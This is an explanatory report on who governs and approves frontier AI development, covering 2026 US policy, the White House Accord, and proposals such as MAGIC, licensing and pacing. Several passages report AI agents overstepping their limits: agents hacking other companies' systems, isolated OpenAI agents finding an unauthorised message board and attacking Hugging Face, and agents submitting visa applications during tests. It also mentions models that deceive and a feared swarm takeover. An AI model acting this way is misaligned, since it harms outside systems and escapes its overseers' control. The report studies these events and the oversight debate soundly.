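# Restricting who may govern or approve frontier AI development

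## What is being restricted, and who decides today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Only a handful of companies build such systems. As the systems have grown more capable, companies, governments and campaigners have come to disagree about who should decide whether to train or release a new one, and what rules its makers follow. Some proposals would give these decisions to a closed group, such as a few named firms, a few states, or one organisation acting for many. Supporters expect this to bring fewer rivals, slower competition and less conflict. Critics expect the group's members to bend the rules in their own favour, keep their position permanently, and fight among themselves.

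### Three powers

A restricted group may hold any of three powers. It may develop frontier systems, allow or stop their training or release, or set the rules, including who belongs to the group. Restricting one of these powers need not restrict the others, though people tend to treat them as one when they talk about "controlling AI". In the United States, for example, any company with the money may set out to develop a new drug, but only the Food and Drug Administration may approve it for sale. Congress wrote the statute under which the agency decides. Voters can replace members of Congress, and anyone who wins a seat can help change the law.

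Limits on who may build frontier AI, approve it or make the rules for it are likely to have different effects. Limiting builders changes the number of rivals, limiting approvers changes who can catch a mistake before release, and limiting rule-makers changes who can later repair the whole arrangement. Licensing, a legal rule that forbids an activity without prior permission from an authority, creates an approver but leaves building open if anyone can earn the licence. A single project, in which one organisation does all frontier development for a country, an alliance or the world, closes building to every other organisation, though it may leave approval and rule-making to outsiders.

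### Three tests of closure

Insiders are the members of the deciding group. Outsiders are the firms, states and publics left out of it. A criteria-based group is one that anyone who meets published conditions may join. A closed group has a fixed membership, and outsiders have no right to join it whatever conditions they meet. Many real arrangements fall somewhere between, and three tests help to place them:

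- Entry: can an outsider who meets published conditions get in?
- Removal: can outsiders remove a member?
- Amendment: can the rules change without the members' consent?

The amendment test is arguably the most important. Outsiders who can change the rules can later make entry easier or create a way to expel a member. If only members can change the rules, a group that now admits newcomers can later make entry harder. The word "published" in the entry test also matters, because insiders can change a secret threshold without anyone outside noticing.

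Both law and cost can exclude people from frontier AI development. A statute that names three permitted laboratories excludes every other laboratory. Without such a statute, the price of chips, electricity and staff may still exclude nearly everyone. A firm shut out by cost can enter without asking anyone once it finds an investor or prices fall, whereas a firm shut out by law needs permission or a new law, and the insiders may have a say in both. A legal requirement can also exclude firms through its cost. For example, a start-up may be unable to pay for a compulsory audit that a large company can easily afford. A group can therefore be formally open to new members even though only its present members can afford to meet its conditions.

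Three more terms recur in the arguments for and against closure. A race is competition in which each developer cuts safety work or time to avoid falling behind. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Internal conflict is a struggle among insiders over control, shares or direction, including cases where a member is expelled, defects or seizes the whole group.

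Regulatory capture happens when a regulator favors the interests of those it regulates over the public's. It can happen without bribery, since an agency that relies on companies for its data, its experts and its staff's next jobs may come to share their worldview. Lock-in happens when the people who live under an arrangement can no longer change it, or can do so only with great difficulty. A treaty that names permanent members and gives each of them a veto over amendments creates lock-in from the start. Other arrangements gradually become locked in as insiders gain money or force. One common guard is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone with the authority to do so renews it.

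### Who decides in the United States in December 2026

No federal statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, and federal policy has moved away from such a requirement since January 2025. On the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump repealed an order by his predecessor that aimed in part to guard against AI risks, as the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports. His administration also cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI regulation.

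The people in charge of building frontier AI therefore also approve it. The executives of each company choose what to train and when to release it. They answer to a board of directors, which can dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but took him back within days. The law doesn't bar any American company from developing frontier AI, but almost none can afford to do so at a time when the leading technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure.

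The general public has no part in these decisions. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to decide how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the technology's benefits, and that a handful of executives and officials settle such questions in private meetings. The essay cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if development slowed. It is an opinion piece, and support in a poll does not establish that a law would be workable, but the figures suggest that the present division of power does not rest on public indifference.

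State legislatures make some of the rules. Several have passed laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California has added a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering a bill with similar elements, the FRONTIER Act. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines.

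### The June order on testing before release

The closest thing to a federal approver dates from 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified benchmarking process that measures AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and sets a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

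The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. In the White House text, the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners. News reports tended to describe it as a review before release, which may suggest a check just before the public launch. The same section rules out any reading that authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

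Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray considers even the narrower version important because it sees the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment (*Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The firm notes that the order is voluntary in form but sets up lasting mechanisms, namely the secret benchmarks and the review window.

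Under this process, the government can examine a model but cannot block it. The process also covers only hacking, so a model with worrying knowledge of biology but modest hacking skill would fall below the threshold. The order adds no limits on who may build models, but the group of trusted partners is less open. The order sets out no published conditions for joining, and because it creates no right enforceable against the government, a company that the two sides pass over cannot use it to demand a place. Trusted partners have none of the three powers, but they benefit from early access to a model that finds software flaws.

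### The Accord of 29 September

Pressure for common rules grew over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the largest developers were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google modeled it on the industry body that oversees American brokers. They wanted it to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

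The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would give its founders substantial rule-making power. 李 (2026) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of that reporting, that the body's remit would include incident-reporting standards, auditor accreditation, and the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation. The founders had not settled who could join, and some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry, above all for developers of open-source models. Austin adds that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI companies' version would have no such oversight.

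The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李. The two men then shaped the document that Trump signed instead. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, says that Zuckerberg conceived the document after a talk with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and circulated a draft. It also reports that Huang gathered support among the guests before a White House lunch. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped with the text.

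The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI in general. It is one page long, 308 words. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD and the founder of Amazon came to the meeting and did not sign, as the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the wording. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

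- It monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keeps them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes what does not.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
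- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they said that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no penalties, no agency in charge of compliance and no certification process. The same commentary still sees value in the external audit because, it argues, managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. That is a fair point about audits in general, but how far it applies here depends on who picks the auditor and what the auditor measures. The Accord settles neither, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

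The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that some of the accord's measures were already in place or had been promised before. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom.

The clause on regular meetings could be the most important part of the document if it works as an antitrust waiver, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and Amodei, who wants the companies to "pace the frontier" together, has said that they would need a narrow waiver from the government to do it.

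There is reason to doubt that it does, because a one-page statement cannot suspend an act of Congress and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the President prefers. Some have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow development, and Crowell & Moring thinks the meetings themselves may raise antitrust concerns. Austin reads the clause as a favour the administration can withdraw, so officials may approve coordination they like and save antitrust enforcement for coordination that slows the industry down. If Austin is right, the companies write the standards, but within limits that the executive branch sets informally and can change.

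### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It can make recommendations, coordinate, and pressure companies, but it cannot itself license or forbid a model.

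The Force's leaders hold legal powers in their other posts. The clearest case is Ferguson, whose agency opened an inquiry into several of the Accord's signatories weeks before he joined the Force. Austin sees a way to make the companies comply. A company under inquiry may well find the Force's requests hard to refuse, whatever their legal status.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the Accord, and Michael of a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar events. The members also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications,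 and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

Two days later Clayton sounded less hands-off. He described the government as "the cop on the beat" and cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The Force was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). Such a requirement would give the government more information but no power of approval.

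The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend how the government should handle them. Sources differ on whether this period began with the announcement on 4 October, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027, or with the adoption of the charter, which would make it 12 February.

The companies' own deadlines fall just before either date. Officials met the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, which it now owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls that keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are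 to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have the independent board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others. The article mentions no consequence for missing a deadline. The deadlines still make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, because an outsider can at least ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

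### The Accord under the three tests

The evidence is mixed on whether other companies can join the accord. No published account describes a procedure for admitting a seventh company or any conditions it would have to meet. But Zuckerberg told reporters it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and its opening principle covers every company. Any developer can adopt the four layers without signing, but it cannot by itself join the meetings where the signatories write their standards. The six companies at the December meeting were the same six as in September, so membership has been fixed in practice so far, whether or not anyone intended that.

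No one has reported a way for outsiders to remove a signatory either. This matters little for now, because companies don't need to be members to build models. A company that left or broke the Accord could keep training them. Outsiders who want to discipline a signatory have to use other means, such as a state law, a lawsuit or an FTC inquiry.

The amendment test gives different results for the law and for the companies' own standards. Congress can pass binding rules without asking the six signatory companies, and the states have already done so, so the companies have no formal veto over the law. But there is no account of anyone outside the companies helping to write or change the standards that come out of their meetings, except the administration's working group, whose powers over the text are unclear.

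The Accord does not legally restrict who may hold any of the three powers. Anyone who can afford to build frontier AI may still do so. Each company still approves its own models. Its auditor reports to a committee of the company's board and, as far as anyone has reported, cannot block a release. Rule-making, however, could become closed to outsiders. If the six write detailed standards over the next year or two and Congress later turns them into law, a firm that was not at the meetings would have to obey rules its competitors wrote and pay the cost of complying.

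## Which proposals would give the decisions to a closed group?

Proposals for restricting frontier AI range from a single laboratory for the whole world to a safety law that any company could satisfy. Supporters or critics describe several of them with words such as "exclusive" and "cartel", but most would give only one or two of the three powers to a closed group.

### One organisation does the building

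*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early and unusually strict proposal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The proposal would make a single international facility the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. A treaty would set up the consortium, and its signatories would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power anywhere else. The United States proposed a similar monopoly for dangerous atomic activities in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

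Each member state would first order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to refuse any training run above the limit. Most AI developers rent their machines from such companies. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because the companies already track the size of the jobs they run. Later, the members would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules. MAGIC would lower the limit as better algorithms let developers get the same results with less computing power.

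MAGIC's member states would make the rules, but the facility itself would both build more powerful systems and decide when to build them. It would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly expand their capabilities. Otherwise it would stop and wait for new research.

The United States and China might found MAGIC with a first group of supporters, but the founders would have to promise early on that any other country could join. Membership would not guarantee access to the laboratory, whose scientists would have to pass security checks and show that they had expertise and no conflicts of interest. A country could be a full member, and receive its share of the scientific and economic benefits, without seeing the most advanced research. The proposal has no voting rule or procedure for amending the treaty, so it is unclear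 how much say a country that joined late would have.

Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think testing a finished model comes too late. Dangerous abilities could appear during training, so they think someone must watch the whole process and be able to stop it, and that this is possible only in one tightly controlled place. Companies outside the monopoly could keep making narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud. They concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a fallback.

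A partnership between the United States and its allies would limit frontier AI development to a smaller group of countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments and companies from these countries should carry out frontier training runs together, at facilities with extensive security controls. They would start with a pilot project, increase the investment in stages, and only then bring in the remaining projects. Companies could presumably keep training their own frontier models until then. Agreements with adversaries would come after the remaining projects had joined.

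Belfield proposes two other international institutions alongside the partnership. An International AI Agency, named after the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. A country outside the partnership could therefore get these chips by meeting known standards, but this would not make it a member of the partnership, which consists of the United States and its allies. National regulators would approve training runs and releases, and each country would still write its own laws.

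The argument for a joint project starts from the cost of training frontier models. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Its data centre would draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people, and would require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. If only the richest companies and states can afford this, the realistic alternatives to a joint project are projects run by a technology giant or a single state. Belfield expects a joint project to be more legitimate, more secure and less hostile to other countries than either. He acknowledges that the case is much weaker if better algorithms let small developers catch up without huge data centres.

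Another design would restrict only pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. One organisation would do all the large pre-training and assess the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It would also do any further training those two tasks need, including training AI agents to help with its research, and the law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five separate companies would then adapt the models, build products on them, sell access, and check the safety of particular uses.

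The split is meant to end the race among Western developers without creating a company that sells the most powerful AI to everyone. The pre-training organisation could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend monopoly profits on lobbying. It would still face foreign rivals. The design leaves open who would enforce the ban on its other activities, and whether the organisation would stay within its limits while it controls the most capable models in the West.

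### Few builders, many owners

The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more companies that people worldwide could own. He thinks the present situation is already close to this model, and that supporters should resist changes away from it, such as nationalisation.

Bostrom's proposal has versions with one builder and with several. In his most detailed example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", gets a large lead with government help. The government could give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive antitrust enforcement so that it can buy them. None of this requires a law against other builders, but a competitor without chips would have little chance. In the version with several companies, the government gives no such help and anyone with the money can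 build. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions, but he notes that a company with close rivals has less power to hold back a harmful product, because a rival may sell it instead.

Outsiders could take part by buying shares. Foreign governments could buy them too, even those the United States regards as rivals, perhaps up to a cap of 20% for any one country. But investors' control would not necessarily match their share of the profits. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could hold the other two classes. The company could give the 1,000-vote shares to "key parties" as founders' shares.

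Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a company's shares carry 1,000 votes each and the other 99% carry one vote each. Every 100 shares would then carry 1,099 votes, and the holders of the 1% would have 1,000, or about 91%. The general public could own nearly all of the company, and be entitled to nearly all of its profits, but still be outvoted on every decision. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes should be spread widely. How widely votes were spread would depend on how the company distributed its founders' shares.

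The host government could stop the company from releasing a product the government considers unsafe, or halt the development of more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreign owners to sell. Other governments could vote their shares and regulate AI products at home. If the United States broke its promises, they could, as a last resort, seize any of the company's data centres on their territory.

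Bostrom prefers this arrangement partly because property law already exists and most powerful people have an interest in upholding it, whereas a new institution made for AGI would be untested. Rival states that own part of the company may also feel less need to race against it. He adds an argument from fairness that uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, shared a nationalised project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership is slightly more equal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This comparison concerns money more than power, since unequal voting shares would make control more concentrated than ownership.

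### Two states make the rules and nobody builds

MAGIC and the allied partnership would each continue frontier development but change who runs it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping it, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

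Their draft agreement sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval from the coalition's authorities, who also monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without approval or monitoring.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability. For the same reason, the agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

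Enforcement would depend mostly on finding the chips. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing ones, and the coalition would track new ones through the supply chain. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also affect organizations much smaller than the largest companies. People could still use existing AI systems.

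The closed group in this proposal is the Executive Council, which governs the agreement and initially consists of the United States and China. The council may expand "as appropriate and necessary". The authors expect it to add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, but this doesn't entitle any of them to a seat. The wider coalition aims to include as many countries as possible, but joining it doesn't give a country the power to make rules. Countries that refuse to join could face economic sanctions.

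Scher and colleagues argue that the small council reflects who currently has power over AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent to a change. They want to be able to change the training limits quickly as technology develops. Under the amendment test, however, a country outside the council would live under rules that two other countries can change.

They argue that a halt has to cover every country because otherwise the next developer would catch up. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They reject licensing and a joint global project because they think nobody, including a regulator, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Readers who think alignment is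 easier will have less reason to accept a complete ban, though the authors argue that a halt would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and war.

### Building with permission

Licensing does not limit the number of developers. In the domestic part of his proposal, Belfield describes how a government could introduce licensing in steps. At first, a company would have to notify the government before any training run above a threshold, for which he cites 10²⁶ FLOP. Next, it would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, which operators of nuclear power plants already have to write. In time, the regulator could require approval before a run, as regulators do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, and forbid any run whose risks it could not confirm to be low.

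The regulator would make a second check before release, using independent tests to decide whether to authorise the model. If the results weren't good enough, it could ask for more tests, further training or stronger safeguards. Companies that refused oversight would lose the right to gather the large number of chips a frontier training run needs.

A new company could enter on the same terms as an old one. Belfield thinks compliance would cost little compared with training, and he wants the threshold to rise over time so that it catches only a few very large systems. Developers below it would carry no comparable burden. He favors acting before training, when nobody can yet test the model, because developers often discover what a system can do only once it exists, and by then someone may already have stolen it.

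Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed requiring permission only for the second gate. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls for a law requiring companies to let a qualified outside tester examine every model above a computing threshold. Axios reported on the essay that month in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could bring on the other three dangers sooner. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks.

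Amodei considers the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, the closest analogy to his proposal. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. He would limit the power to block to the four listed risks and add protections against political favouritism. Anyone could still build a frontier model, but his proposal goes well beyond the voluntary process in that month's White House order, which he welcomed as an incremental step.

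He explains the timing by saying that the dangers had become easier to specify. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, a detailed law might have forced companies to spend most of their effort on requirements that later turned out to matter little, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier systems pose a real threat to computer security. He is also open to stricter measures if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

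For states, the June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. It would begin with countries that have similar values, then admit others that are "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Membership would therefore depend on criteria, and staying out would put a state at a serious disadvantage. The criteria include safeguards against using AI for repression, which an authoritarian government could hardly accept without changing how it rules.

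### Pacing the frontier

By September, Amodei no longer thought that testing was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must also pace the improvement of their models. They could keep training, but they would take longer to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their more capable successors. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), drawing on an investigation by the research organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found an unauthorised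 message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by one company's chief executive, and the Hugging Face attack did little economic harm.

He also explains why he did not support a pause when others called for one in 2023. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers had little to learn from them. Current models do both, and he thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

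The plan has three steps, which different people would have to carry out:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law now prevents this.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

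The evaluators in the first step would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have badges, desks, laptops and the right to publish bad news, according to Il Foglio. The duties Amodei lists do not include a veto, so the company would still approve its own models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right" without outlining a specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

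Il Foglio points out that the first step restrains only the company that makes the promise, while the other two would also restrain its competitors. In the second step, the companies might agree on thresholds or computing budgets under the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants. A writer for Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages frontier developers from cooperating on safety, and that this problem is most severe for an agreement to pause together.

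Who would set the limits depends on how the second step comes about. If the companies use a waiver to agree among themselves, the present developers make the rules. Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him on this, then objects that the plan would create a cartel. If Congress passes such a regulation, the companies no longer make the rules, though they may still influence the text. Neither route would limit development to a fixed list of companies. A new company that reached the frontier in a democratic country would presumably come under the same limits as Anthropic.

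The third step has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Amodei also suggests a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. The newspaper replies that a satellite can count missiles, but that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Such an agreement would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres, and each government would have to let them in.

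At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by making companies wait 60 to 90 days between finishing a frontier model and using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

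This version leaves more of the rule-making to outsiders. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he says a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that audits will have real force. He says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, even the step that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted voluntarily has been weaker in practice than the September essay described.

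### How closed the proposals are

The table classifies each power by who could hold it under the proposal.

| Proposal | Building | Approval | Making and changing rules | How others get in | What outsiders may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Closed: one facility | Closed: the facility itself | Member states; no amendment procedure | Any state may join; scientists need clearance | Build narrow AI and models below the limit |
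| US-led allied partnership | Closed after it absorbs other projects | National regulators | Participating governments; domestic law stays national | US allies take part; other states can qualify for chips | Train smaller models |
| Single pre-training organisation | Closed for large pre-training only | The organisation for catastrophic risks, companies for particular uses | Not specified | No route into large pre-training | Adapt models and sell products |
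| Open Global Investment, one company | Closed in practice, through chips and takeovers | Host government | Host government for the law; shareholders for the company | Buy shares, with limits on those that carry most votes | Regulate AI at home |
| Open Global Investment, several companies | Open to anyone with the money | Host government | Same as above | Start a company or buy shares | Build competing systems; regulate AI at home |
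| US–China halt | Forbidden to everyone above 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities for medium-sized runs | Closed: a council with two initial members | States can join the coalition but have no right to a council seat | Use existing AI and train small models |
| Licensing | Criteria-based | Public regulator | Legislature and regulator | Meet the conditions | Train below the threshold without a licence |
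| Mandatory testing (June 2026) | Open | Government, after outside tests | Legislature; coalition members coordinate | Testers need authorisation; states meet the coalition's standards | Build models, and release them if they pass |
| Pacing (September 2026) | Open, but slower | Companies, with evaluators checking | Companies together, or governments | Reach the frontier in a democratic country | Develop AI below the frontier |

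None of these proposals clearly reserves all three powers for a closed group. MAGIC comes closest because one facility would both build and approve frontier AI, but any state could become a member. The US–China agreement has the most closed rule-making, but its two founders would give up frontier development along with everyone else. In the one-company version of Bostrom's model, outsiders could own much of the only serious builder, while a foreign government would decide what the company may release.

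Several proposals that sound closed are open, in at least one respect, to anyone who meets their criteria. The MAGIC proposal calls the institution exclusive but would admit any country that accepts the treaty. Amodei's coalition would shut adversaries out of the chip trade, but a former adversary could join by meeting the coalition's standards. Under licensing, an established company has no formal advantage over a newcomer with equally good safety evidence.

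The proposals differ more on the amendment test than on the entry test. A legislature could change a licensing or testing law even if every company it covers objected, and the two initial members of the US–China council could change the training limits against the wishes of every other country. Nobody has yet written the amendment rule for MAGIC or the single pre-training organisation, so the founders could make either of them far more closed than it now appears.

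## Do fewer developers mean a less dangerous race?

A company that spends three more months testing a model gives its rivals three months to overtake it. It can hope that a single rival is testing too, but if it has five rivals, only one needs to skip the testing to put the company at risk of falling behind. Supporters of closed groups infer that each developer removed from the race reduces the pressure to cut safety work. This is plausible, but how much it helps in practice depends on how far each removal reduces the pressure and on whether the excluded developers stay behind.

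### A race between two teams

An early formal version of the argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
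4. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety levels make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skipping precautions when µ is small. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

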